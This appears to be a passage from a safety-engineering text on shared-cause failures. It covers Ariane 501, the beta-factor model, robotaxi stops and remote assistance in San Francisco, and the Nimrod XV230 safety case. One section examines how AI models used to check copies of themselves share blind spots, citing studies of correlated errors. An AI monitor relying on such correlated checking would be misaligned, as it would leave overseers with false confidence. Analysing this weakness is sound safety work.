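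The software's conversion of a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity caused an error because the new format was too small to hold the value. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. According to an extract from the board's report published by Universität Bielefeld, the backup shut down first. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit left.

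The shutdown rule would have made sense for a random hardware fault. Such a fault in one unit gives little reason to expect one in the other, so the safest response may be to shut down the faulty unit and use its backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". In this case the hardware was working. Both units had received similar data and made the same calculation error, so the rule shut both down and all guidance information was lost.

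The calculation wasn't needed. It belonged to a routine for aligning the units before launch, inherited from Ariane 4. There, the routine kept running briefly after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown that stopped in its last seconds. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure that didn't require it, but engineers kept the routine, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

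Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this type and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal velocity value. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

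The supplier tested the units thoroughly for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, which didn't reproduce the error. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the conclusion that specification and design errors caused the loss.

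One recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. This could have helped Ariane 501, but a unit with a real hardware fault might send misleading data. Whether a failing sensor should keep sending data or shut down depends on how likely its backup is to have the same problem.

Designing the backup differently from the main system can help. The experimental braking system described earlier, for example, falls back to a simpler algorithm. But it runs three copies of that algorithm, which protect only against a hardware fault in one of them, and a mistake in the algorithm would affect all three.

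### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. If each of two channels fails with probability p when needed, the probability that both fail is approximately:

**P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The first term covers failures with a shared cause. The second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

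Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the channels are fully independent, β is zero and both fail once in a million demands. If 5% of failures are shared, the calculation becomes:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The two channels now fail together about 5.1 times in 100,000 demands, about 51 times as often as before. Nearly all of these double failures come from the shared causes.

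This affects which improvements are worth making. A third identical channel would reduce the probability of total failure by less than 2%, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all three. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce it only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Halving β, perhaps by moving the channels apart or using different sensors, would roughly halve the probability without making either channel more reliable.

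The value of β also depends on the type of failure. It may be small for a worn part, but it was effectively 1 for the Ariane software error, since both units ran the same code on similar data. The same problem can also affect a whole fleet of identical vehicles, as when a power cut in San Francisco left many robotaxis stopped at once. A single average β could hide these differences.

The more direct of the two common ways to estimate β is to count past failures and find the fraction that were shared. This is difficult because shared failures are rare. Suppose a company has records of 40 failures of one channel, and in two of them the other channel failed from the same cause. The best estimate of β is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. In the example above, the probability of a double failure could then be from about 7 to 170 in a million.

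The other way is to use a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives points for features such as physical separation, different technologies and good maintenance procedures. The total determines β, which is generally between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators and between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process their signals. This gives different analysts a consistent method, but the values rely heavily on expert judgement. The checklist also concerns hardware, so a good score provides little reassurance about errors in shared software.

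Having separate teams write versions of a program doesn't guarantee that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran a million test cases on each of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

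### Copies of one AI model checking each other

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, for instance by reviewing code or watching for unsafe actions. A safety case might treat the checker as a second channel. If the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, it has the same training and many of the same weaknesses. Both copies may also read the same misleading document, an outside cause that could make both fail.

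Two copies of a model won't always make the same mistake. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second copy checking the first may catch a chance error. The second copy may also have different instructions or more information. These differences help less when the error comes from something the model learned incorrectly, because every copy learned it.

An invented example shows what is at stake. A model makes a dangerous coding error in 1 of every 100 tasks, and a checker normally misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If the misses are independent, 1 task in 10,000 ends with an undetected error. Now suppose that 30% of the errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares, so it misses all of them. The rate becomes:

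0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0031

That is about 31 tasks in 10,000. A developer who measured the checker on errors from another source could be wrong by a factor of 31.

Even different models appear to share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

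Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, after accounting for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, which is a particular concern when a model judges a copy of itself.

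In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui tested 14 models and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared in a user's message. A fresh copy of a model that receives the work as someone else's may therefore check it better than the original model rereading its own answer. It would still miss errors that the model can't recognise in either setting.

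None of these results gives a value of β that a safety case could use. The 60% figure, for example, describes how often two wrong answers match, not how often a checker misses an error. The studies also relied largely on benchmark questions, and developers have since released much more capable models.

A developer can better estimate how often the checker accepts wrong outputs by collecting known errors from the model it will review and counting how many it accepts. The estimate is still likely to be too low, because the sample contains only errors that somebody noticed. If people found those errors with the help of similar models, the sample is most likely to be missing the mistakes that all the models share.

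## Robotaxis that stop, and the harm a fallback can do

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its main fallback is to stop. In San Francisco since 2023, one robotaxi has stopped and then dragged a pedestrian, others have got in the way of emergency crews, and a power cut has left many stranded at once.

### The minimal risk condition

The formal name for the stopped state is the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. When the driving system can't continue, perhaps because a sensor has failed or fog has created conditions it can't handle, the car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

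Philip Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that for a "minimal risk condition", J3016 requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even though some other action might carry less risk. J3016 also disclaims any role as a safety standard.

There are still good reasons to stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of incidents and possible remedies, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain that a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. A slower car also does less damage in a crash, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. A car that slows from 30 mph to 15 mph loses three-quarters of its kinetic energy. And if the sensors are failing, a car that keeps driving is relying on bad information.

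This reasoning concerns the car's own movement and, as Tandon and colleagues point out, assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Other drivers can go around it on a quiet street, but a driver behind it on a freeway may not have time to avoid it, and a fire engine may not have room to pass on a narrow street.

In an engineering report filed with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained.

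| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless hidden fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
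| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more severe the fault, the worse the place where the car stops. This makes sense if only the car is considered, because a badly impaired system should not steer across traffic to the kerb. But a car in state 5 is the most likely to block a lane and the least able to move out of it. In states 3 to 5, a field team has to fetch the car, so the safety of the stop depends heavily on how soon the team arrives.

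### Whether a halt in a live lane should count

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that J3016 needs a "floor", a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company can argue that a car stopped in the middle of a junction has reached the same condition as a car parked at the kerb.

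The floor would affect how a system is classified. A level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system needs a person to take over. Smith reasons that a car waiting for remote help is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably the better label. That would be awkward for a driverless service, because level 3 assumes someone is ready to drive.

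One objection to a rule against stopping in lane is that some cars can't do any better, and the rule might encourage designers to keep a car moving with impaired sensors. Smith's comparison with a human driver answers most of this objection, since a person whose engine dies also stops in the lane. The harder case is a car in working order that stops until someone confirms what its sensors have detected, when a human driver would usually edge forward.

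Smith says the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". That name would be more accurate, but without a minimum safety requirement, the same stops would still qualify.

### How a Cruise car stopped and then dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no one inside was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

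Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, used the car's data to reconstruct what followed. Koopman merged Exponent's timings with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
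| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It sets off again, with her underneath |
| +5.8 | It detects that its wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. The car had stopped in less than two seconds, but it started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

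#### Why the car moved again

The car could respond to a collision like this in two ways. An emergency stop would have kept it where it was. An "outermost lane stop", which Cruise used for less severe collisions, made it pull over, away from traffic.

To choose between them, the system had to determine which part of the car had made contact. It used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors (lidar). Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view. The system calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it chose to pull over.

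Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system classified the position as unacceptable and drove on to find a better one. If the map had been correct, the misread collision might have caused no further harm.

A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The system detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

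Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so it would have been hard to foresee with an FMEA of the car's parts. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard.

#### Whether the car could have avoided her

The two analyses differ on whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent's summary says the collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, citing a later page of Exponent's report, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

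By a rough calculation, a car braking hard from 18.4 mph on a dry road (at an assumed 0.8 g) needs about 14 feet to stop. That leaves about 7 feet, or just over a quarter of a second, for the computer to react and the brakes to take hold. A human driver would almost certainly have been too slow by then. Exponent's benchmark is that most drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds.

Koopman thinks the car had a better chance earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing the car's lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but it didn't account for that possibility.

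#### What a short wait would have cost

The second movement is much less disputed. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman's shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), says that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

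Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while. Koopman suspects that this mattered to the designers, because stranded Cruise cars had already attracted intense criticism. He presents this explanation as plausible but has no documents to prove it. If he is right, a remedy for one hazard made another worse. A team with separate hazard log entries for "car blocks traffic" and "car moves after a collision" could improve the first without noticing the effect on the second.

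The response after the final stop was also weak. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. When firefighters and police arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. Cruise's incident team first graded the event as a minor collision and took about two hours to raise it to the top grade. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, following a dispute over what Cruise had told regulators about the dragging.

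### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The Cruise accident involved one car, but a cautious fallback can also fail across a whole city. Two years after that accident, a substation fire cut power to up to 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This worked much of the time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. With so many signals out, these requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion.

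The company introduced the confirmation checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and says they were effective in smaller outages. They seem to have been a reasonable safeguard for a small fleet and to have become a weakness as the fleet grew. Each check needed someone free to answer it, and the outage left many cars waiting for an answer at the same time.

The figure of 7,000 is hard to interpret alone because Waymo's account leaves out how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited and how many junctions they blocked. If the number of attempts that went badly were only 1% of that figure, there would still have been 70 obstructions in a city where traffic was already gridlocked.

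The power cut also left police and fire crews with less time to deal with stranded cars, because they were directing traffic at key junctions (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*). Smith observed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who handled requests in the order they arrived could easily waste time on a car that was still blocked.

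The power cut may also have affected the cars through mobile networks, which need electricity and which the cars use to reach remote staff. Smith suggested that lost communications might explain some of the stops, but he was speculating and hadn't asked Waymo what backup it had. Waymo blames the spike in requests and doesn't mention network trouble. A safety case should still examine the possibility, because a citywide power cut can be a common-cause failure that both increases the need for remote help and weakens the connection to it.

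Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

### Remote assistance as a shared resource

Remote assistance is affordable because a few people serve many cars. Waymo has about 70 assistants, split between the United States and the Philippines, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian-language article that summarises other reporting. Tandon and colleagues report 70 operators on duty at any time. Neither source gives the number working during the outage.

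A calculation, in which every figure except the 70 helpers is invented, shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. Suppose each helper handles one request a minute, and the company has 1,000 cars. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every 50 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the chance of more than 70 in a given minute is far below one in a trillion. The team looks generously staffed, and months of records would support that view.

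Now a power cut makes each car ask once every 10 minutes. The helpers face 100 requests a minute and can clear 70, so the backlog grows by:

**100 − 70 = 30 requests a minute**

The backlog levels off once 300 cars are waiting or getting help, because those cars don't send new requests. The other 700 then send 70 requests a minute, exactly what the team can handle. Each request now takes a little over four minutes instead of one, and three in ten of the company's cars are standing still at any moment.

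Small changes make this much worse. If the scenes are confusing and each request takes two minutes, the number of stopped cars rises to 650. It also rises to 650 if requests still take one minute but stopped cars get in each other's way, so that each moving car makes a request every five minutes. If both happen, 825 of the 1,000 cars are stopped.

The delay comes from waiting for a free assistant, so a faster data link would barely shorten it. The wait lasts several minutes, while Blasting News reports average connection delays of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

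The company could hire more helpers. In the first version of the example, 30 more would be enough to stop the backlog growing, but they would have almost nothing to do on ordinary days. It could also make the cars request help less often. Waymo is doing this, at least in part, by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests should mean fewer blocked lanes, but the cars then make more decisions alone, including some that a person might have corrected.

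Managing the queue better might also help. Smith has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once demand exceeds capacity, and thinks this could make delays spiral. He would also like companies to treat the fleet as one system, so that they first free the cars that are blocking others. One study has applied STPA, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between parts, to fleets in an outage.

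#### What has to go right when a car asks for help

Companies tend to describe remote workers as advisers. Waymo's give the driving software suggestions without controlling the car. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that they are nonetheless essential to safety, since current robotaxis can't manage unusual situations well enough without them. He lists four conditions for the arrangement to work:

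- The car must recognise that it needs help.
- The helper must understand the scene, including what happened before the call.
- The helper must have enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- The helper must rarely give a dangerous answer, because the car may have no way to detect the mistake.

The Cruise car failed the first condition when it pulled over without waiting. The outage was mainly a failure of the third condition. On the fourth, Blasting News describes a case reported by the National Transportation Safety Board in which a remote worker told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus whose lights were flashing.

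The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. *Automated vehicles*, a paper on how cars leave a minimal risk condition (not the British consultation with the same main title), notes that the helper must find out why the car stopped, then return it to traffic or arrange its removal. The helper relies mainly on the stopped car's sensors for information, so if bad sensor data caused the stop, the helper may be looking at the same bad data.

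Senator Edward Markey (2026) told the US road safety regulator that companies' policies and qualifications for remote operators "vary widely", and urged it to investigate. Koopman wants companies to plan for surges caused by power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens.

### Blocked emergency crews

A robotaxi that stops without crashing may still contribute to a death if it blocks an ambulance. According to a San Francisco Fire Department report from August 2023, stopped Cruise vehicles initially kept an ambulance from leaving the scene of an accident. The patient later died. Cruise disputed the department's account (Li, 2023, *San Francisco robotaxis*), and the available facts don't establish whether the delay affected the outcome.

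On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, while emergency crews were trying to reach a mass shooting. A police officer soon moved it out of the way, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). Here too, nobody has shown that the obstruction changed the outcome for any victim. But a safety case can't treat such a stop as harmless just because the crew got through.

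Blasting News reports that at a hearing the next day, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said emergency workers were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance and that public services couldn't sustain this. According to the article, police or firefighters had to move a Waymo car at least six times in recent months. In one case, a fire beside a freeway in Redwood City had slowed traffic, and the car couldn't get past even with remote help. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call.

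At the hearing, Waymo said it had trained more than 30,000 emergency workers and strengthened its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis. It gave no figures for the extra staff.

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 reports of problems between automated vehicles and the people around them. The reports include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and several cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather, partly blocking traffic and a ramp. One report concerns a delivery robot, and others concern cars that drove through emergency scenes or away from police. The collection helps show how stops go wrong, but it can't show how often, because it omits stops that caused no trouble and is, as Tandon and colleagues say, a small sample.

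Their account of the Cruise accident is also misleading. They say a sudden stop made matters worse, but the car did the extra harm by moving off again. It needed to stay still for longer, which is a different remedy from the one in North Beach, where the cars needed to get out of the way.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand the people directing traffic, including their gestures and spoken instructions. One gesture-recognition system they cite was right almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions, but its performance in smoke or heavy rain, which are common at emergencies, is unclear.

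### What regulators did

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency did not say how many incidents there had been. It said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

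NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the kind of shortfall that ISO 21448 covers, so a company can't answer by showing that its components are reliable. The agency also said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that obstructing a crew is more than a minor software anomaly. On that view, a company should not treat these conditions as rare or give the events a low severity class in its safety case.

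A few weeks earlier, Texas introduced regulations that require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June. A response plan could be useful because it covers what happens after a robotaxi stops.

California's 2026 rules already require a structured safety case, but in November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles took stronger action and banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris, and the patrol vehicles had to block its path, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides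 on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. The department still called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

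A rule telling robotaxis to stop less would not have helped here, because these cars had failed to stop. Flooding shows the same difficulty. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. That November, its cars stopped and blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco, and the company paused service there (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). There is no evidence that the earlier fix caused the later stops. But a developer who tested only whether a car stays out of deep water would count both a safe detour and a blocked junction as a pass.

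### What crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo defended its record after the outage by citing more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety". Its account of the outage includes no crash rates. That much driving can provide good evidence about common types of crash if the comparison with human drivers uses similar roads and conditions.

Crash statistics are much less informative about a citywide failure, because they count only collisions. A car that delays an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything adds miles to the record but no crashes. If the patient dies, the death won't appear in the company's crash rate.

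Miles are also the wrong unit for this risk. An outage tests the whole fleet and its remote staff together, so a thousand cars in one power cut provide something closer to one trial than a thousand. Suppose a company has been through three major outages without a citywide stoppage (an invented record). Even if the three were independent and typical of future ones, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a stoppage in the next outage would be:

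1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So the record would be compatible with a stoppage in almost two out of three outages. Another 100 million miles with the lights working wouldn't change that figure.

Robotaxis could still be safer than human drivers overall, since a fleet might save more lives by preventing ordinary crashes than are lost in its occasional citywide failures. To make that comparison, an assessor would need to know how often the cars block lanes or emergency vehicles, and for how long. Blasting News reports that Waymo declined to say how often someone has had to recover one of its cars in person.

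## Why analysts and reviewers overlook connected hazards

The safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The hazard log already had an entry for the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how so many people had handled that entry without acting on it.

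### The fuel and the hot duct

The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the wing meets the fuselage. A duct carrying engine air at about 400 degrees ran through the bay. It let the crew shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the duct passed close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where leaked fuel could collect.

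Neither the fuel nor the duct would have started a fire alone, and the combination took about 20 years to develop. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra cooling pack to it in about 1979, so the duct carried hot air for much of the flight. In about 1989, British Aerospace added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which created another way for fuel to escape.

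Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling. It would have left through a relief valve ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through joints and seals. It then probably reached the duct through a gap between two types of insulation, according to a government statement published by WiredGov (2007). The first fire and smoke warnings came 11 minutes after refuelling, and radio contact ended five minutes later.

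Some doubt remains about the cause, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought a leaking fuel coupling was as likely as an overflow. BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, said the cause would "never finally be determined", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports.

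If the overflow explanation is right, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* concludes that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. An analyst who went through the parts one by one, asking how each could break, could easily have missed this route to a fire.

### How the hazard log treated the danger

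BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

The duct fire was hazard H73. BAE Systems left it "Open", meaning work on it was unfinished, and "Unclassified", meaning it had no risk grade. Of all the hazards, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified. The project team later graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader said that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

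The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that made a fire seem less likely or easier to control.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay has fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and worn areas, and some ducting had none |
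| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| No link between the relief valve and the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel from the valve could re-enter the fuselage further back |

Anyone with access to the maintenance records should have doubted the leak figure. If it was a rate for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have needed 30 million flying hours to produce 30 leaks. Forty aircraft flying day and night would log only about 350,000 hours in a year.

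The error about the duct mattered more than its place in a long list suggests. An analyst who believed the duct was hot only during engine start could assume that fuel overflowing during refuelling would normally meet a cold pipe, and so treat the overflow and the ignition source as events that hardly ever coincide. In fact, the duct could be hot every time the crew refuelled.

### What each organisation failed to question

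Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

The project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. It graded H73 without checking whether the protections in the safety case existed.

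QinetiQ was responsible for catching such mistakes, but it never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

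The project team and QinetiQ provided far less protection than two reviewers should. Both relied on the same misleading presentation from the company whose work they were supposed to check, so both reviews failed.

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, were the people most likely to notice the errors. A flight engineer, for example, could easily have corrected the statement about the duct. But the crews and engineers took no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available at only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

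Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The evidence for this is fairly strong, even though investigators tend to overestimate how obvious a danger was because they already know what caused the accident. H73 was already in the log, the leaks were on record, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished. The overflow route would have been harder to find than the leaking coupling, because someone had to connect a valve in one part of the aircraft with a duct in another.

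### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. The people working on the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

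The 30-year record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had been there for only about half of that time, so the earlier flights provided little evidence about the risk of an overflow. The Military Aviation Authority also mentions three earlier Nimrod losses, including one in 1995, when the crew ditched after a fire they couldn't put out. Those accidents had other causes, but they should have made people more careful about citing the fleet's history as proof of safety.

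Peter Wason's 1960 paper *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* reports the classic demonstration of this habit. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal he told them whether it fitted. The rule was that the numbers went up. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "add two each time", and then tested sets like 8, 10, 12 that fitted their guess. These sets also fitted the real rule, so they could not show that the guess was too narrow. Only six students announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

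Engineers can make the same mistake with real equipment. Boeing, for example, believed that a short circuit in the 787 battery would cause only smoke, and its certification plan left out the test most likely to contradict that belief. But Wason's students had no training in hazard analysis and nothing at stake, so the size of the effect in his experiment doesn't necessarily apply to safety engineers.

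The limited evidence from real safety arguments supports the same conclusion. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) examined three arguments, two about European air traffic management and one about an underground nuclear waste store, and found faulty reasoning in all of them. They combined these findings with a survey of general textbook fallacies to produce a list of fallacies for people who write and review safety cases.

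Their list has eight groups, ranging from circular reasoning to misuse of statistics. Three of the fallacies in it help explain how a connected hazard can escape notice:

- **Arguing from ignorance:** treating the lack of evidence against a claim as proof that the claim is true. "We know of no way that fuel could reach the duct" says as much about the search as about the aircraft.
- **Ignoring available counter-evidence:** leaving out facts that weaken the claim, such as the Nimrod's maintenance records.
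- **Fallacious composition:** concluding that a whole system is safe because each of its parts is safe.

Fallacious composition is the most relevant fallacy here because safety cases often divide the top claim into one claim per hazard. An assessor could accept sound arguments that fuel leaks and hot ducts are each manageable, and still have no argument about fuel leaking onto hot ducts.

The study shows that professionally prepared safety arguments can contain faults that an outside reader can identify. Three arguments are too few to show how common these errors are, and a fallacy doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, since people sometimes give bad reasons for true conclusions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which has reviewed many safety cases as a regulator, found similar problems in poor ones. The Military Aviation Authority's list of such problems includes assertions in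 place of reasoning, unstated assumptions, and major hazards that nobody had identified.

Nimrod is imperfect evidence for confirmation bias, however, because some of what went wrong had simpler causes. BAE Systems deliberately withheld information, and QinetiQ's representatives didn't read the reports, so they couldn't have interpreted them in a biased way.

### How a list hides what it omits

Safety cases often claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence. Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, used this claim as an example of an argument that looks neater than the reality behind it. The word "identified" limits the claim to hazards already in the log, so a reviewer can check every entry without learning what is missing.

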